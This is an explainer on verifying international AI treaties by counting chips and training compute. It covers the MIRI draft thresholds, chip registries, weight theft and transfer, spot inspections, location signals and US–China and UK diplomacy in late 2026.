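# Treaty verification by counting chips and training workloads, and whether it would register a stolen or transferred frontier model

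## What these treaties would check, and the ways a state can come to hold a frontier model

Treaty verification by counting chips is a proposed way for states to check that their rivals respect an agreed limit on artificial intelligence. The parties to the agreement would list the specialised processors used to build large AI models, keep those processors in known places and hand over evidence of what they computed. A verifier, either an international inspectorate or a rival state, would compare the evidence with the rules. The idea draws partly on nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of each other's missile sites despite deep distrust. As of December 2026, no such treaty on AI is in force, but there are draft agreements, a growing technical literature and some early tests.

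The limits concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of ability yet reached.

### Weights, training and the arithmetic of chips

An AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a developer feeds data through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of adjustment, known as fine-tuning or post-training, also count as training because they change the weights. Inference is the use of the finished model to compute an answer to a question, which leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run inference.

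Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out many simple calculations at once. One such calculation on real numbers is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. It depends on four things:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × seconds of running × share of the peak that the chips reach in practice

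NVIDIA's H100, a chip so common that analysts use it as a unit of capacity, has a peak of about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second. At 40% of that peak, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The same work would take ten days with 100,000 chips and about 340 years with eight. A treaty can therefore limit training by limiting chips, since a state with very few of them cannot make up the difference by running them longer.

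### Why inspectors would count chips

Techniques for examining a model directly are too weak to prove its properties to a distrustful outsider, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists. The brief recommends computing power as one of the more promising things to verify, mostly because chips are physical objects. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share, a chip is in one place at a time, draws power and gives off heat. Inspectors can count chips, and owners can withhold them. Frontier training also needs a great many chips, since the computing power developers used for it roughly doubled every six months over the preceding decade.

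Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to the UN board, one firm, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Chipmakers also rely on few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how such agreements could be enforced, lists three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and only one maker, ASML, of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors who watched these few factories would see nearly every new chip as it was made, but chips already sold would be harder to track.

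In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) calls a large frontier run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is finished. A verifier who learns of the run at that stage can still object. Daley also acknowledges that training compute is a stand-in for capability, which is what governments care about. Developers can get new abilities out of an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, without a new training run.

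### From known chips to "no forbidden training"

The proposals use different combinations of three instruments. A chip registry records the type, number, identity, owner and location of AI chips. Declared sites are data centers that a party reports to the verifier and opens to monitoring. Workload logs record what the chips computed and when, and are kept by the chips or by equipment around them.

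Together they support the inference that no forbidden training run took place in a country. The inference holds if the registry lists every AI chip in the country, every listed chip sits in a declared site, the logs account for all the work those chips did, and none of that work was a forbidden run. Each premise needs its own evidence, and the conclusion no longer follows if a smuggled chip was never listed, a site was never declared, or a log was edited. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of verification in much the same way. Newly made chips must go into monitored facilities, inspectors must find the existing chips that a party has hidden, and the monitored facilities must not be able to break the rules.

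The conclusion is only that no training run happened on particular chips after monitoring began. A verifier who has established this beyond doubt still knows nothing about the files on the country's disks.

### Four routes to a frontier model

A state can come to hold a frontier model by training one, receiving the weights from an ally or a commercial supplier, stealing them, or downloading them if the developer has published them. Renting access over the internet does not count as holding the model, because the supplier keeps the weights and can cut the customer off.

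A state that obtains a copy of a frontier model can use it without a large training run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a single cluster of only a few. The published weights of a top open model take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a terabyte of weights, and a few more provide working space. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed.

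The gap between the chips needed to train a model and those needed to run it may be smaller than the terabyte figure suggests, because that figure comes from open models and the leading closed ones may well be larger. Even at ten times the size, though, the weights would fit into the memory of about 125 H100s, roughly one-eightieth of the low estimate for training. The scale of use matters more than the size of the model. A few chips can run one copy or serve a few users, but a state that wanted thousands of copies working day and night on weapons design or AI research would need a large installation. Barnett allows that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on clusters big enough to be monitored already. A state running only a few copies would therefore be very hard to detect by counting chips. If it ran thousands, it may have plenty of visible chips, but the verifier would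 still have to distinguish their use from ordinary commercial inference.

Security writers have worked out theft in more detail than any other route. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the US government's readiness, describes an illustrative scenario in which an American developer pauses work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state, probably with an insider's help, steals the weights and uses the model to build stronger ones. Any such theft is easier to detect after it has happened, when detection is less useful, and no government can "unrelease" weights that have spread. The paper also quotes an earlier security report's estimate that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

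A transfer between allies may involve no crime or intrusion for anyone to notice. If a developer shares weights with a limited group, Barnett thinks that authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, but that it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy. After an open release, thousands of people may have the weights within days, and having them no longer distinguishes one state from another.

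A holder also cannot easily prove that it no longer has a model. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved checkpoints, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

### What it would mean to register an acquirer

An acquirer here is a state or group that holds a frontier model it did not train, whether through theft or transfer. Verification registers an acquirer if it produces a record from which the verifier could tell that the acquirer holds or runs the model, even if the record doesn't show how the acquirer got it. An inspector's note that a party owns 5,000 chips and uses them for inference would not be enough, because the party could be running a modest model of its own.

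A party could have exactly those 5,000 chips, all listed and at declared sites, with honest logs. Its intelligence service then copies a rival's best model, and some of the chips begin to run it. The registry is still correct and the logs still show inference, so the verifier would correctly conclude that nobody trained a forbidden model there. Which of the proposed designs, if any, would give the verifier a record that the chips had begun running a different model?

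People who favour training limits have a reasonable answer to the complaint that their designs neglect this case. If the limits prevent anyone from creating a dangerous model, there is nothing to steal. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that advocates a halt to the most advanced AI development, makes this argument. Under such a regime, states could go on running existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. But Barnett also warns that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor inference, down to small clusters able to run the model, and containment "may prove prohibitively difficult". The answer therefore depends on the assumption that no such model exists when the treaty enters into force and that nobody, including states outside the treaty, trains one afterwards.

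Daley writes that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". By then the verifier has to deal with both the party that broke the rule and whoever has the copies.

### The proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals is a convenient overview of the field. Four are plans for agreements: MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's plan, and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other four are studies of verification methods, by Wasil and colleagues (a different paper from the one on emergency preparedness), Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. Several of the methods go back to Shavit's 2023 paper, which is not among the eight. The years below follow Koopmanschap and Barten, though some of these texts circulated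 in earlier versions.

| Proposal | Year | Aim and characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 2023 | Verify what a training run computed without exposing its secrets; track chips from the factory |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2024 | Detect violations through inspections, satellites, power use, financial intelligence and whistleblowers |
| Scher and Thiergart | 2025 | Catalogue the available mechanisms, up to a hundred of them |
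| Baker and colleagues | 2025 | Verify rules on large-scale development and deployment through six layers of checks |
| Harack and colleagues | 2025 | Verify agreements with inspectors, on-chip and off-chip monitoring and approval before training |
| MIRI draft agreement | Nov. 2025 | Ban training above a compute limit; gather chips into monitored sites; restrict some research |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 2025 | License developers; require approval before training; fit chips with kill-switches |
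| Aguirre | 2025 | Require approval before training and cryptographic proof of what a run computed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | Cap chip production; control exports; make compute providers identify their customers |

The proposals differ in which of the three instruments they include. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, while the eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would track chip production instead. Three include rerunning declared workloads to see whether the results match. Only the MIRI draft would have parties gather their chips into monitored facilities. These counts reflect whether a proposal includes a measure, and are little guide to how thoroughly it develops that measure. The comparison covers only agreements that work through hardware, and none of its 34 kinds of measure is a record of who holds a model's weights.

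### Diplomacy in late 2026

The US and China are discussing something much looser than these treaties. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal did not cover chip export controls. After a summit in Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up such a channel and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, although Wu, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), saw no major breakthroughs. Plans for the dialogue, in Shenzhen, included sharing methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

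President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Euronews' headline that day was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed on one principle, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government chooses what to send through an alert channel, so such a channel falls well short even of the modest bargain Daley imagines between Washington and Beijing, in which both sides would have to declare large training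 runs in advance and accept monitoring of them.

The broadest initiative is the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November and which Britain would seek to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends and stays "out of the hands of bad actors". The last phrase comes closest to addressing states that acquire a model without training it. The announcement does not propose counting chips or limiting training. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

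Britain is putting this effort ahead of an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will need the support of the United States and China, as Chatham House points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). On 4 December the Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relayed a Politico report that American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable make consensus hard to reach.

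## Setting the limits: which training runs and which chip clusters count

Anyone drafting such a treaty must first decide what to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), whose paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the MIRI draft, would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. They count computation instead, as the other drafters do, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

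### Four quantities a treaty can limit

The most common measure is the total number of operations in a training run. A developer can estimate it in advance, which gives an inspector a figure to approve or refuse before the run begins. Regulators already use it under the European Union's AI Act, presuming that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such rules, every existing regime of this kind uses training compute as its trigger, and none attaches a duty to inference. The drawback for a treaty is that an inspector cannot determine the total by looking at the chips, because it depends on what they did over weeks or months.

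The speed of a cluster, in operations per second, is easier to check, because an inspector can calculate it from the number and type of chips without learning anything about the software. A speed limit also gives inspectors more time, because a slower cluster takes longer to finish a forbidden run. But the limit applies equally to a company that uses its chips for something harmless.

A limit on memory closes a gap in the speed limit. Developers can spread a training run over several distant sites, each keeping a whole copy of the model and exchanging updates with the others only occasionally. A party could try this with many small clusters, each slow enough to be legal. If each cluster also has little memory, it can train only a small model. It can still run a much larger model than it can train, because inference needs little memory beyond the weights.

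Drafters can also limit the later training of existing models. The case for this is stronger now that developers get large gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which they reward a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, discussed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before that stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings, but a rule that covered only initial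 training would have missed gains of this kind. Kaplan warns that such a rule could also push developers towards smaller initial runs and larger later ones.

### The published limits

Only the four plans for agreements contain numbers, and Koopmanschap and Barten collect those numbers in an appendix. The MIRI figures below match the articles of the draft itself.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on speed above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP per second) | Later training of existing models |
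|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | none |

The limits in the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Much of the difference comes from how drafters handle not knowing where danger begins. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows, so they chose a limit below the size of many models already in use. They compare this limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

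*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre set the same limit on total training compute, 10²⁷ FLOP, but different limits on cluster speed. *A Narrow Path* allows 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s at half precision, and Aguirre allows 10²⁰, or about 100,000. A cluster at the lower limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while one at the higher limit could get there in 116 days, leaving a verifier far less time to notice.

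### How the MIRI limits fit together

The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly, as any computation that optimises a model's parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not cover prompting a model. A developer cannot reduce the operation count by switching to less precise numbers, because the rule uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations.

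A run of up to 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Above that, the party must report the run before it starts, hand over all the code, give access to all the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the treaty's technical body may make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. For post-training, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP.

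The hardware limit applies to any "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with more combined speed or more combined memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore form a covered cluster, but two do not. Parties must keep covered clusters at declared sites but may leave smaller sets where they are, unmonitored.

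The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its half-precision rate. Scher and colleagues assume that a skilled user gets half of that in practice, which they call realistic but optimistic:

16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, the largest unmonitored cluster, with 16 undeclared chips, would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would take two years to reach the main ban's limit of 10²⁴.

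The limit on later training is easier to break on a permitted cluster. Sixteen H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so a party with a suitable model could break the limit in that time, provided that the model and the extra data needed for training fit into the cluster's memory.

### Is 16 too few?

A 16-chip limit looks far too low compared with the largest training runs. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take 16 H100s about 2,000 years at half their 16-bit peak. Even if better methods cut the compute needed tenfold, a treaty could permit 64 chips and such a run would still take about 50 years. On this view, the draft subjects small laboratories and companies to inspection for very little benefit.

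But a tenfold improvement may take only about two years. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fell threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would shrink to less than 10²², and 16 H100s could finish it within a week. So the argument for 64 chips works only if progress in algorithms soon slows or stops.

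The rate of progress also determines how long a fixed limit stays useful. Estimates vary widely, and Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the low end of that range and in less than 14 months at the high end. To keep restricting the same capabilities, the verifier would also have to shrink the permitted cluster. If progress were threefold a year, the cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

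Average rates of progress can mislead in either direction. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The evaluator METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the years from 2022 to 2025, though Radar Digital adds that measures of capability did not speed up to match. But many new methods help little at small scale and much more at large scale, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Rates measured at the frontier may therefore overstate how quickly a run of 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP becomes dangerous.

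The MIRI draft deals with this partly by restricting research into better training methods. It also lets the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and since the council would at first consist of the United States and China, either country could block approval. Scher and colleagues think the cluster limit may have to fall to eight H100s. They did not set the initial limit lower partly because small clusters are hard to find.

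### The limits against the models of 2026

According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban at 10²⁷ would not have applied to any of those models, and Anthropic could have made each run ten times larger and still complied. The 10²⁵ tiers in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's plan would have done better, requiring a licence for any of these models that took more than 10²⁵ operations.

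IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew a similar lesson for domestic law on the same day, saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

The disclosure covers most of the models, but not necessarily the strongest. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute, and he used a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0. That is under a third of the 10²⁷ limit. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model might take 1.5 × 10²⁷, which would exceed the limit.

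Nesov also argues more generally that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If recent methods have cut the compute needed for training to a third, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s 200 years. Such savings are therefore a much bigger problem for the high limits than for the rule on small clusters, at least until algorithms improve a good deal further.

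The MIRI ban may have the opposite problem, because many existing models already exceed its training limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Their limit would stop developers from training at that scale again, but the existing models would remain.

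### Fine-tuning a model that somebody else trained

The limits in the MIRI draft apply to either a training run or a set of chips. Article IV bars a party from conducting or permitting training runs above the limits and requires it to report certain other runs in advance. Copying a finished model involves no training run, so Article IV's limits do not apply to it. Scher and colleagues explicitly accept this for existing models. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, because developers have published the weights of so many, but feasible to prevent large modifications.

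One broader rule, in Article I, forbids parties to deploy artificial superintelligence as well as develop it, so it would apply to a state that stole such a system and ran it. But the draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a stolen frontier model may be very useful to a state without coming near that capability.

For a party that holds a model it did not train, the training limits work out as follows.

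| What the party does | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Keeps the model, or runs it unchanged | No training limit applies |
| Fine-tunes it before entry into force | No limit |
| Fine-tunes it afterwards with up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Fine-tunes it afterwards with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report and approval before the run |
| Fine-tunes it afterwards with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban, unless the technical body makes an exception |

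The 10²³ limit on post-training depends more on when the fine-tuning happens than on when the model was first trained. The draft defines post-training as any training run after a model's initial training, plus any training of a model that existed before entry into force. Under that definition, the limit covers further training of a model stolen in 2025 as well as one that a state outside the treaty trains in 2028. The commentary makes this slightly less clear by explaining that the limit is meant for older models, so a party with a newer one could argue that only the general limit of 10²⁴ applies.

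The definitions and Article IV also leave unclear whether compute from successive runs on one model is added together. The EU rule counts cumulative training, but the MIRI limits, read literally, apply to each run separately. A party might then fine-tune the same model several times, using slightly less than 10²² FLOP each time, without reporting any of the runs.

How much this matters depends on what the party wants to change. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For DeepSeek-R1, 1% of the total is 4 × 10²² FLOP, which a party would have to report but could lawfully use. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 1% is 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold for the ban.

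*Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting frontier models for national use, gives a real example. The further training took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model and 1.6 × 10²³ for the smaller. The MIRI draft would have banned both runs, though both are far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. An earlier step, which adjusted the models' values, took only 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a large model and 1.2 × 10²⁰ for a small one. The small one needed 49 chip-hours, or about six hours on eight chips. A state that wanted only to change a stolen model's values this way might use a twentieth of the compute that triggers a report, or less.

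*A Narrow Path* would in principle cover such cases, because its licensing requirement depends on whether a change increases capability, not on how much compute it takes. The verifier would still have to detect the change.

A party that needs more compute than the fine-tuning limit allows can instead use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. This can give comparable capabilities for much less compute. Because the new model starts from scratch, its training counts as initial training under the MIRI definitions, so the ban begins at 10²⁴ instead of 10²³.

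An acquirer that goes above 10²² FLOP and obeys the rules has to let inspectors in. They would see the code and data, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the final one. The draft does not list the origin of the starting weights among the things a report must contain, but the technical body may request further documents and could ask where the weights came from.

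## Building a chip registry and keeping it true

A training limit restrains a party only on the chips the verifier knows about. Scher and colleagues therefore devote two articles of the MIRI draft to tracking chips. Article V covers chips that exist when the treaty takes effect, and Article VI covers chips made afterwards.

Chip registries had been proposed before the draft. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory of who owns each AI chip, from which inspectors could pick chips at random and examine what they had computed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, made a registry the first stage of a "Secure Chips Agreement". The agreement's members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that comply with agreed safeguards, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports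 of nuclear material.

### From the wafer to the rack

An AI chip starts as one of many identical circuits that a factory prints on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. The same plant or another one then cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. A packaging plant mounts the dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which usually come from a different company. The finished chip is then tested and installed in a server.

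Under Article VI, monitoring of logic dies and memory starts at fabrication and continues through packaging, testing, assembly, sale and installation. Counting the parts before packaging gives inspectors an independent check, because they can estimate how many chips should come out of a packaging plant from the number of good dies and memory stacks that went in.

Shavit would start tracking chips at fabrication because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make them at 14 nanometres or finer, while the plants that cut and package chips were less concentrated. Inspectors could film the key machines at the fabrication plants and then require secure transport between each step. If a wafer or die disappeared, its most recent holder would have to account for it. The record of who held each chip, called a chain of custody, would continue until the chip reached its final owner.

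Some of the same factories also make phone processors. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could currently tell the two apart easily, because AI chips have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. AI chips are harder to recognise from outside a crate. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants, but a crate of chips has no distinctive size or weight. The draft leaves the exact definitions and monitoring methods to future annexes.

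Article VI halts chip production wherever inspectors cannot track it, until the treaty's technical body accepts the tracking arrangements. This clause could matter a good deal in China, which is building its own supply chain. If tracking proves infeasible everywhere, Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of new AI chips. Even with good tracking, the Executive Council could cap annual output to prevent any party from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

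Each chip also needs a unique identifier. Without one, a party could move a thousand chips from one site to another between inspections and have them counted twice. Shavit relies on a number burned into the chip that the owner cannot change, and Belfield suggests either a unique digital ID or a physical mark added during production. The MIRI draft has a weaker requirement, asking for serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available".

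### What an entry holds and when it changes

Each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to submit its first register. For each covered cluster, the register must list the location, the type and number of chips, their identifiers and the connections between them. The party must then submit an updated register at least every 90 days.

A party could move many chips in the three months between updates, so the draft also requires it to announce any planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, even within its own borders, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. For a transfer between countries, both sides must agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. In an emergency, a party may move chips first and report as soon as practicable.

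Chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, while sales to anyone outside the treaty carry a presumption of denial. Sales of the machines that make chips need the consensus of the Executive Council even between parties, because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a factory can supply a country long after it has left the treaty.

The registry counts broken and surplus chips as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Otherwise a party could report a thousand good chips as scrap and install them somewhere else. The owner may not destroy chips without oversight or salvage parts without permission. Shavit's design is less strict about breakage. Owners would report it, and a large loss would lead to an investigation.

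The register lists only chips in covered clusters, so sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay off it. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such "loose" chip and its sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once parties have catalogued the clusters. Parties need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody gathers loose chips into a larger set. A thousand eight-chip servers, each in a different building, would hold 8,000 unregistered chips. Connecting them to work together would break the treaty, but inspectors would have to learn of it from sales data or an informant.

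Belfield would build a registry in stages. At a minimum, it could begin with reports from six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chain of custody and random audits would follow, then security features on the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last stage. This is more modest than the MIRI register, since it needs only a few allied countries to cooperate and starts with companies that already track their stock. But Belfield expects China to stay outside, at least at first, so the registry would provide little information about chips made and used there.

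### Sales records and the chips already sold

The simplest test of a register is whether the numbers add up:

chips made = chips in the register + exempt chips + chips destroyed + chips missing

The left-hand side is a count for chips made under inspection, but for chips that companies sold before the treaty, it has to come from sales records and estimates. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all. The stock is now much larger. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company.

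That leaves 4.5 million chips, or about 22%, without a known owner. Not all of them are hidden, since many probably belong to smaller firms or public bodies whose purchases attract little attention. By demanding invoices from distributors, governments could trace more of them than outside researchers can. But the MIRI register requires each chip's location, and knowing which company owns a chip doesn't establish which building it is in.

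A register could match the estimated total of 20.2 million chips to within 1 per cent and still omit enough for a forbidden training run. One per cent is about 200,000 chips, twice Barnett's higher figure for training a frontier model.

Some chips are missing because smugglers have moved them. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China. The number of smuggled chips is much less certain, but one criminal case suggests the possible scale. In March the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*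 (2026).

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 chips. The number in this case may be quite different, since servers contain other expensive parts and the shipments may have included other chip models. But if the charges are true, a single smuggling operation may have moved tens of thousands of chips. That is hard to reconcile with Belfield's 2024 judgement, based on most assessments at the time, that diversion was relatively small and insignificant.

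### Spot inspections

An inspector can take an entry from the register, go to the rack it names and read the chip's identity. Checking every chip this way would be hopeless, but a random sample goes a long way. If a fraction p of the entries are false, the chance of finding at least one false entry in n random checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a party lists 10 million chips but has secretly moved 100,000 of them, or 1%. An inspector who checked 300 of the listed chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Belfield uses the same logic to argue that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that a diversion large enough to matter would leave many false entries.

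The calculation assumes that the party cannot put the chips back before the inspectors arrive. It also covers only registered chips. Inspectors cannot sample a chip that was never registered, so finding one depends on the factory and sales totals or on searches for undeclared sites.

### What a location signal proves

A chip can provide evidence of its location between inspections. A server sends it a random challenge, the chip signs the challenge with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Reuters described this method in a report on an early plan for American legislation. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The true limit is usually nearer 200 kilometres, since light moves more slowly in optical fibre. Timings from several servers narrow the area.

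An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer. Belfield considers this method harder to fake than satellite positioning or an internet address. The reply proves only that something holding the chip's key answered from within that distance. If an owner managed to extract the key, a cheap device in the expected country could reply in place of a chip held elsewhere. Shavit counts key theft among the main threats to the hardware such a system relies on.

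A chip that fails to respond doesn't prove a violation either, because it may be broken or switched off. Belfield describes a stronger feature that requires a chip to have a regularly renewed certificate to keep working, so the issuer could disable diverted chips by withholding the certificate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand competent state attackers would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions would be possible within months.

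The method is also imprecise. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that it would give a general, country-level location. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough for export control, which usually involves checking whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, but a treaty inspector needs to know whether the chip is in the declared building or in a warehouse across town.

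### Location checks in late 2026

NVIDIA already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

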